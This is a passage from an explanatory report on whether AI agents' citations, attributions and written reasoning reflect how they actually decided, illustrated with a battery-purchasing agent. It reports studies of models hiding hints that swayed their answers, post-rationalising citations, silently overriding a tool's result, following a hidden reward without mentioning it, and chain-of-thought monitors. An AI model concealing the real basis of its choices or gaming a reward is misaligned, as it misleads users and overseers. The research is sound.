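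To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare these options using people who have real purchases to make. They could randomly assign each person an agent that acts immediately, one that asks questions, one that shows an editable interpretation, or one that both asks questions and shows an interpretation. In half the cases, they would secretly instruct the agent to misread the request, for example by considering only price. In the other half, they would let the agent work normally and count how often people spoil a good interpretation, as they did with the alarm plan. A little over 90 misread requests for each kind of agent would usually be enough to detect an increase in correct purchases from 30% to 50%.

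The researchers would need to record separately whether people noticed the misreading, whether the agent acted on the correction, and whether the buyers were still happy with the purchase a few weeks later. If people with a preview caught misreadings that the agent's questions did not reveal, and ended up with better purchases, that would strongly support making the task definition visible. If they caught the misreadings but the agent kept choosing by price, developers would have to fix the agent before a better display could help. The untouched cases would test the reliability view. If the agent that acted immediately did as well as the others in those cases, most users could do without the preview for that kind of purchase.

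## Do cited sources show what an answer rests on?

An agent with the right goal can still work from poor information. The buyer can't see what the supplier agent reads, so the links in its answer are usually the only evidence of where it got its facts.

### From question to citation

A model that searches the web usually goes through five steps:

1. It turns the request into one or more search queries.
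2. A search engine finds matching pages or passages and ranks them.
3. The system gives the model the text of the highest-ranked ones.
4. The model drafts an answer from this text and from whatever it learned in training.
5. It attaches references, either as it writes or once it has finished.

Much of what the search finds never reaches the model. In an experiment that Wallat, Heuss and colleagues describe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), the system found 30 passages for each question and passed on five. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering with the help of retrieved text.)

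*CITECHOICE* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a system modelled on commercial AI search. The model must search before it answers and cite one of the supplied pages for every factual sentence. On its last turn, it must answer from the best sources it has unless none is relevant, so it may cite a poor page because it found nothing better. The rules also give the model no way to mark a fact it remembered from training.

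A list of cited links leaves out the agent's search queries, the pages it read and rejected, and what it learned in training. A buyer would find it more useful to see that the agent had searched for "cheapest e-bike battery" and never for "battery recall" than to see three links to suppliers.

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, compared search logs with citations in 13,929 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant sites and cited five. Google's Gemini models ran no search for 34% of answers and gave no citations in 92%. OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to cite nearly everything they read, but 7% of their citations were missing from their own logs. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs. If so, even a buyer who asked for the log would not see every page. Leaving out a page that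 repeats another does no harm, and these products have changed since, but the study shows that readers may learn little about a search from a short list of links.

The agent may also be more likely to omit sources that disagree with its answer. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to supply the citation in 599 places where human authors had cited a paper. About a third of the human citations contrasted the cited paper with the author's own point, but only about 10% of GPT-5.1's citations drew a contrast, even with live web search. A buyer given three favourable pages about Arden can't tell whether the agent found no unfavourable ones or left them out.

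### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that most later audits build on. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that supports only part of its statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations fully support it together but no single one does.

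Suppose the supplier agent writes five sentences:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Full support? | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden charges €49 a pack. | Arden's price list | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Its packs have a safety certificate and a three-year warranty. | The certificate; the warranty terms | Yes, from the two together | 2 of 2 |
| Arden delivers within four weeks. | Arden's delivery page, which gives six weeks | No | 0 of 1 |
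| More than 40 bicycle makers use Arden's packs. | None | No | None given |
| Bexley charges €51 a pack. | Bexley's price list; a news story about its factory | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their sentence, so citation precision is 67%. The agent could raise both scores to 100% by deleting the sentences about delivery and customers, along with the link to the news story. The buyer would then have a perfectly cited answer that still didn't mention Arden's recall.

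### What the audits found

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people judge answers from four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) to 1,450 queries each. On average, 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers that seemed most helpful often had the least accurate citations, perhaps because answers copied closely from their sources were easy to support but included irrelevant material.

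The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC later tested AI assistants on news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU (2025) reported at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. The sourcing results varied widely between assistants, with significant issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of each of the others'. The assistants were improving, according to figures from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, which show significant issues in 51% of answers in a BBC study of February 2025 and 37% in the later work.

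Research agents are a harder case, because they may combine dozens of pages into one report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models 130 research questions. A program paired each claim with its link and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the share of citations judged to support their claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

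The researchers also varied how many times two of the models could use their tools, mostly to search. More research made the citations less accurate:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, passed fact check | Claude Opus 4.6, passed fact check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

This test was strict because the program applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the judge failed any claim whose support was uncertain. A model that writes longer passages after more searching could lose marks for that reason alone. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites different results from two other benchmarks. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% in one, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality in the other. The error rate evidently depends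 on the task and the marking rule, and newer models may do better on all of these tests. But none of these figures would justify accepting an important claim just because it has a link beside it.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces where such errors start. Many research systems divide the work among several agents, and information can be distorted as it passes between them. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the main agent, which coordinates the others, and most of those concerned citations. Only the agents that summarised a single document made few mistakes. If a system showed the buyer the original passage beside each claim, the buyer could catch errors introduced in the later steps.

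### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation can pass all of these audits and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also helped cause the model to make it. Suppose a model states from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a page that supports the statement and cites it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the answer looks the same as it would if the model had taken the fact from the page.

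A correct citation is enough for a buyer who only wants to confirm Arden's price. Faithfulness matters when the buyer tries to correct the agent. If the price came from the agent's memory, telling it to ignore an outdated price list may not change the answer. An unfaithful citation also makes the agent appear to have weighed the evidence before reaching a conclusion, when it reached the conclusion first.

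To test for this, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model Cohere built to answer with citations. They took a short phrase from one of the model's cited answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that did not support the answer. Then they asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random passage, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

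Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without planted words. The control showed how misleading a raw citation rate can be. When they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, it cited them every time, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that it already cited.

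With the control in place, the effect remained for relevant but uncited passages. The model moved its citation to the doctored passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still there. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points or more.

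These experiments show that matching words can attract a citation, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. The model might have read about Ledger in the right article and then cited the wrong one. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested memory more directly by changing facts in the retrieved passages. If the passages gave 1962 as the year a tower opened, the researchers would change it to, say, 1987 throughout and ask again. A model that answers 1987 has used the passages, and one that still answers 1962 has relied on memory.

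Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. The share of claims from memory depended on how far the researchers moved the date in the passage. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it was 4.6% when they changed the year by two to five years and 16.3% when they changed it by more than a century. The higher figure probably overstates the model's reliance on memory, because a model may use a passage and still reject an absurd date in it. An early version of the test also left the original year in passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the rates until the researchers corrected it.

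The models usually followed the page even when they could answer without it, which is somewhat reassuring. Without any passages, the same version of Qwen2.5 could produce the original value for 220 of the claims, but with them it gave the altered value for 191 of those. The largest model, with about 15 billion parameters, did even better in about a quarter of cases, reporting both the altered value and the one from its memory and adding that the source seemed wrong. But reliance on memory rose with size within the Qwen family, from 1.2% to 13.3%. Also, nobody can run the full analysis on leading commercial models, because their developers don't release the necessary probabilities.

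Unfaithful citations are hard to spot in ordinary use. One obvious method is to delete the cited page and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Given one claim from memory and one from a page, this method would tell them apart only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because the model can often take the same fact from another page. Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic checks of whether a page supports a claim did no better than chance, which they attribute to the nature of such checks. That explanation is only partly convincing, since their altered pages contradicted the remembered claims and a competent checker should have noticed. It does hold for unaltered pages, where the remembered fact agrees with the cited page and a checker has no contradiction to detect.

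In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the internal parts of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, that affect whether it cites a document. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which changed its tendency to cite. That tendency depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. This suggests that citing and answering rely on partly separate processes in the model, at least for simple questions like these.

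A system could label the facts that come from its training. *CiteEval* (2025) counts no retrieved page as a proper citation for a statement that rests entirely on learned knowledge. A label such as "From training, not checked" would be less impressive than a link to Arden's website, but it would show the buyer which facts to look up.

### Tracing an answer to training text

If a fact came from training, a developer might try to show the text the model learned it from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does something close to this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, for exact matches with the model's answer. It can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary because its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

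OLMoTrace first finds the longest phrases in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It keeps the least common ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, then retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds. If the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, for example, the user can see web pages with the same words and judge whether they are reliable.

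Yet Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of differently worded pages, and the matching page may have made no difference. The tool can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code broke up the exact matches, so the true source of longer passages no longer ranked first.

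The direct way to prove that a document influenced an answer would be to retrain the model without it, which takes too much computation for a large model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) instead trained a finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much more likely it became to state a given fact. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact, but a method based on the model's gradients, which describe how training on a passage would adjust the model, was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to state it. Some of those passages didn't contain the fact but reinforced what the model had learned about common names or types of relationship.

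The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew, so the problem may be smaller in today's much larger systems. Still, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that tracing methods based on text overlap, gradients and internal states only partly agree about which documents mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces outputs by looking for similar training text, and describes this method as a proxy for influence and not a causal account.

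### Do sources help people judge an answer?

Even imperfect sources could be worth showing if they help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person used an invented AI called Theta to help answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants didn't know that Theta was right half the time. They saw its answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, not necessarily how an AI reached it.

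| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a useful disclosure should do. People agreed so often with wrong answers presented without explanations or sources because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers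 when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

Sources alone produced the highest accuracy partly because Theta was wrong so often. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, they would have scored 69% with sources alone and 74% with both, because doubting it would more often have meant rejecting a correct answer.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who had sources but didn't open them and about 20% of those who had none. The people who opened sources may simply have been more careful, and most of them still answered incorrectly. Kim and colleagues recorded far more clicking, on about 64% of occasions, in a smaller study in which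 participants thought aloud in front of a researcher. This fits the earlier finding that people check when it seems worth the effort, since being watched probably makes checking seem more worthwhile.

Links can affect people who never open them. Participants were more confident when sources were present, and several wrote that links made an answer more credible. This effect did little harm in this experiment because every source was real, relevant and mostly accurate. The audits suggest that people often get worse sources, and a link to a page that doesn't support the claim might make a wrong answer more convincing.

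An experiment with bad sources as well as good ones would do much to settle whether disclosure improves judgement. Researchers could randomly vary whether the AI is right and whether its cited pages support the claim, contradict it or merely concern the same topic. Some participants would see links, some would see the relevant sentence quoted beside each claim, and some would also see the agent's queries and the pages it rejected. A few of the wrong answers should leave out something important, such as recommending Arden without mentioning the recall. Requiring a random half of participants to open a page before answering would separate the effect of reading a source from the effect of seeing that one exists.

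Disclosure would pass this test if it led people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, even when some of the sources were poor. If links to irrelevant pages raised agreement as much as links to good ones, designers would do better to quote the evidence or leave the link out. If only the people who saw the queries noticed the missing recall, a record of the agent's search would help the buyer more than a longer list of citations.

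## Does the stated decision path match how the AI decided?

A full log of searches and pages would still not show how the agent weighed what it read. To learn why it preferred Arden to Bexley, the buyer could look at scores for each factor or read the agent's written reasoning. The agent's developer could examine the calculations inside the model. Researchers have compared all these accounts with what the systems actually do.

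### Dividing the credit among factors

Many feature attribution methods use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a cost or gain among the players who produced it together. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) treats the features as the players and the model's score as the amount to be divided.

Suppose a program rates battery suppliers out of 100, using only price and delivery time. It gives Arden 90 and an average supplier 50. To divide the 40-point difference, the method swaps Arden's values in one at a time:

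| Price | Delivery time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 50 |
| Arden's | Average | 70 |
| Average | Arden's | 60 |
| Arden's | Arden's | 90 |

Arden's price adds 20 points if it goes in first and 30 if it goes in after the delivery time. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

price = ½ × (70 − 50) + ½ × (90 − 60) = 25

delivery = ½ × (60 − 50) + ½ × (90 − 70) = 15

The two values add up to the 40 points. For *n* features, the formula is:

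φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the model's score when it has only the features in the set S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out feature *i*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*. The number of sets doubles with each new feature, so most programs estimate the result.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so somebody has to choose what to put in its place. The example used an average supplier's values. Suppose the buyer instead compares Arden with Bexley, which scores 80. Arden's price with Bexley's delivery time scores 83, and Bexley's price with Arden's delivery time scores 87, so price gets 3 points and delivery 7. Both calculations are correct. Price is the main reason Arden beats an average supplier, and delivery is the main reason it beats Bexley. A buyer who sees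 one pair of point values without knowing which supplier Arden was compared with could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between supposedly interchangeable methods was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.) The paper argues that many of these disagreements are between methods that measure different quantities and so shouldn't be expected to match. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and also explained it mainly by differences in how the methods measure effects.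 This is a reasonable defence of the methods, but it is little help to someone who has a single chart and doesn't know which quantity it measures.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones. A misleading zero can occur when opposite effects cancel out. For example, if adding Arden's price first lowers the score by 10 points and adding it second raises the score by 10, the price's Shapley value is zero, even though it changes the score in both cases.

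Attribution suits a program like this one, with only two inputs. For the supplier agent, attribution would score every word the agent read, which would be hard to use and wouldn't show the order of the agent's steps. Written reasoning is much easier to follow, so its accuracy matters a lot.

### Planting a hint

A language model produces one token at a time and can use the text it has already written. Its written reasoning can therefore be part of the calculation, like the working in a long division. But the model may also arrive at an answer before it writes any reasoning, then write an argument that leads to it, and a reader often can't tell which has happened.

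Researchers usually check with a hint test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor favours B. They keep the cases in which the model's answer moves to B. The cue presumably made the difference in those cases, so faithful reasoning should mention it:

faithfulness rate = answers that moved and whose reasoning acknowledges the cue ÷ all answers that moved

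If 200 answers move and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 50 of them, the rate is 25%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models' answers shifted with cues such as an expert's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the answers, but the models did not mention these cues in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

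Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a text hint moved the answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search, and passed the ones it missed to a panel of three other models:

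| Hint | Answers that moved | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags above the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
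| Somebody obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows how much the result depends on the marking rule. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's belief as an acknowledgement, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model writes that a professor favours B, works through the problem as if that didn't matter, and arrives at B, the keyword search counts an acknowledgement but Claude may not. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and updates to the model could account for the gap. A few answers may also have changed by chance, since Young asked each model each question without a hint only once.

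The most worrying result for users is that the final answer, often the only part they read, usually leaves out the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression. The cause may also be that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but either way the user doesn't learn about the hint.

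Training can change these rates. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were usually right. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the wrong hints too, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training made it mention them much more often. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples from another training method. In one, seven versions of a model all switched from the correct answer to a number-sequence problem, 1, to the hinted 0. The version trained with the new method tended to name the hint in such cases, but it still gave the wrong answer. A user who saw the hint named could at least remove it and ask again.

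Comparable figures for the newest commercial models are hard to get because most leading developers show users only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic, assessing its own model, wrote in 2026 that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 was "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This is a different standard from the hint test, because reasoning can be a good guide to what a model will do next without mentioning everything that influenced it.

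### False or incomplete?

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating written reasoning as an explanation. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning also described it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 on medical AI. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that some of the reasoning that appears unfaithful is incomplete. On this argument, if a model weighs a professor's opinion along with the chemistry but writes down only the chemistry, its written reasoning is incomplete but not false.

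*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models questions about people along with misleading suggestions, such as that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician. The models sometimes accepted the suggestions and sometimes rejected them. When their answers were opposite, their reasoning was still 96% as similar as when their answers matched, and usually only the final step differed. GPT-4o was an exception, because its reasoning did change with its answer. If nearly the same argument can lead to either conclusion, a reader can't tell from it why the model chose one.

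Other researchers change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps one at a time. When a film review combined terrible acting with a beautiful story, removing a step changed the answer 35% of the time for Claude Opus, 30% for GPT-OSS-120B and 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These models depended less on their written steps when a review gave one clear signal. MiniMax-M2.5 depended on its steps in at least 66% of cases on every task, even for one-word reviews. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserted errors into the reasoning, and also found that task difficulty affects how much the written steps matter.

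A step can also look important without affecting the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important each step seems to a reader with how much it affects the answer, and cites research in which models kept writing long after their answer was fixed. A person who checks only the most impressive step may therefore be checking one that had no effect.

### When a model has to write it down

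When a calculation is too long for a model to finish while producing a single token, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that written reasoning is much more informative in these cases. The usual tests instead involve hints so simple that a model can use them without writing anything.

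METR gave three models hard maths problems with whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical, and used only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then added one of 131 clues. Some clues simply gave the answer, while others had to be worked out. One was an email with a puzzle about how long a piece of pasta was before a donkey ate 3 inches and left 8. The target answer, according to the email, was 4 more than the solution, which makes it 15. If the model then got the maths problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

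In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model might have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those were doubtful.

This result depends on what counts as faithful. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed about multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR calls this unfaithful in the strict sense, because the model invented the dream, but faithful in a relaxed sense, because the explanation includes all the arithmetic. By the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The relaxed standard suits a developer who wants to know what kind of reasoning took place. It is less suitable for the buyer, who needs to know whether a price came from a supplier's quote or an old advertisement.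 Correct arithmetic with an invented source would badly mislead the buyer.

METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to detect from the written reasoning whether a clue had been used, without showing it the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the runs in which the model had solved the problem without one. It did almost as well when the clues were simple and the reasoning often didn't mention them, presumably because a sudden correct answer to a hard problem looks suspicious. But if only one run in a hundred used a clue, a detector this accurate would raise about four false alarms for every clue it correctly detected.

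The experiment covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, and METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), so the donkey puzzle, which might have required written reasoning in 2025, might not require it now. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports more generally that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

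METR's argument is partly reassuring about the supplier agent. The agent probably needs notes to compare quotes from several websites over many steps, so the notes are likely to show much of the comparison. But it doesn't need notes to interpret "best" as cheapest. It could do that before it writes anything, and its written reasoning might then start with prices without mentioning other meanings of "best".

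### Looking inside the model

A developer can examine a model's internal calculations instead of relying on the model's own account. Between reading words and producing them, a model works with long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to neural activity in the brain. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for following these calculations in *Circuit Tracing*, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a stand-in for the model out of features, parts that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. Then they drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to a particular answer. To test the graph, they suppressed features in the real model and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

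In one example, the model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the rough size of the sum, the other worked out that the last digit was 5 because 6 and 9 make 15, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned this description from people's explanations of arithmetic, and learned its own method separately, by getting sums right. The stated method is a good way to check the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model got there, so it would be a poor guide to which sums the model is likely to get wrong.

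These graphs take expertise to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible, and score it like this:

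variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions contained much, but not all, of the information in the activations.

A description can score well and still be false, because the training rewards only the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes in the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. After this, the model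 usually stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the poems were odd.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and had relied on that instead of the tool. A graph of the model's features supported this. The user would naturally have believed that the answer came from the tool. If the tool had been right and the model wrong, the user would have believed the same thing and received a wrong answer.

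In a simpler test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the difference to the activations as before, odd answers became much more common. This is better evidence of a hidden cause than the description alone, because changing the supposed cause also changed the behaviour.

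The descriptions also contain made-up claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it. The researchers trust general themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur from token to token, and use other methods to check what they find. Claims about the text are easy to check against the text, but mistakes about what the model "believed" are harder to find because nobody can look that up.

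It is also unclear how much these tools add in ordinary cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations without planting a hint. It changes something in the request and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Interpretability tools did not improve the explanations in these tests. Researchers chose the rabbit and the rigged calculator for close study, so success in those cases doesn't show that a tool would reveal why an agent preferred one supplier in routine work.

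### How faithful are people?

People's accounts of their own choices have similar faults. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. This is close to a hint test, with the position as the hint.

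In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give a participant the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down.

These studies strengthen the objection that it is unfair to demand more of a machine than of a colleague. But the comparison can also understate the problem. If a company has ten buyers, each has their own unnoticed habits, which may partly offset one another. If one model replaces all ten buyers, the same unnoticed habit can affect every order.

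How closely an explanation must match the AI's actual decision process depends on what the explanation is for. A buyer can check a price against a quote without knowing how the AI chose it. Someone who has been refused a loan and suspects discrimination needs to know the real cause, because a respectable reason that didn't influence the decision would hide what happened.

A buyer who wants to correct the agent needs stated reasons that would change the result if they changed, but doesn't need a record of every calculation. Suppose the agent writes that it dropped Corran for lack of a quote, so the buyer calls Corran, gets a quote and gives it to the agent. If the stated reason was the real one, the agent should now consider Corran. If the real reason was that Corran's website was hard to read, the call was a waste of time.

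The buyer can test whether the agent's stated reason decided its choice, and this is far easier with an AI than with a colleague. A colleague who has already chosen Arden will remember doing so and may defend the choice, while an agent can start again with no memory of its first answer. Suppose the agent says it chose Arden on price, and it picks Arden in 18 of 20 fresh runs. The buyer then raises Arden's quote above Bexley's and runs it 20 more times. If it still picks Arden 17 times, price was not the deciding factor, however sensible the explanation sounded. The test takes little effort with a small set of documents, but a long task with live websites would be harder to repeat under the same conditions. It also covers only the reasons that somebody thinks to vary.

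## Do explanations make people and AI decide better together?

An explanation can describe exactly how an AI reached its decision and still not improve the person's decision. To test whether explanations help, researchers usually give one group an AI's advice and another group the same advice with an explanation, then compare how many correct decisions each group makes.

### Small average gains

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. The studies compared people who had an AI with explanations to people who had only the AI's advice or no help. The results are standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of scores so that different studies can be compared.

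| Comparison | Participants | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
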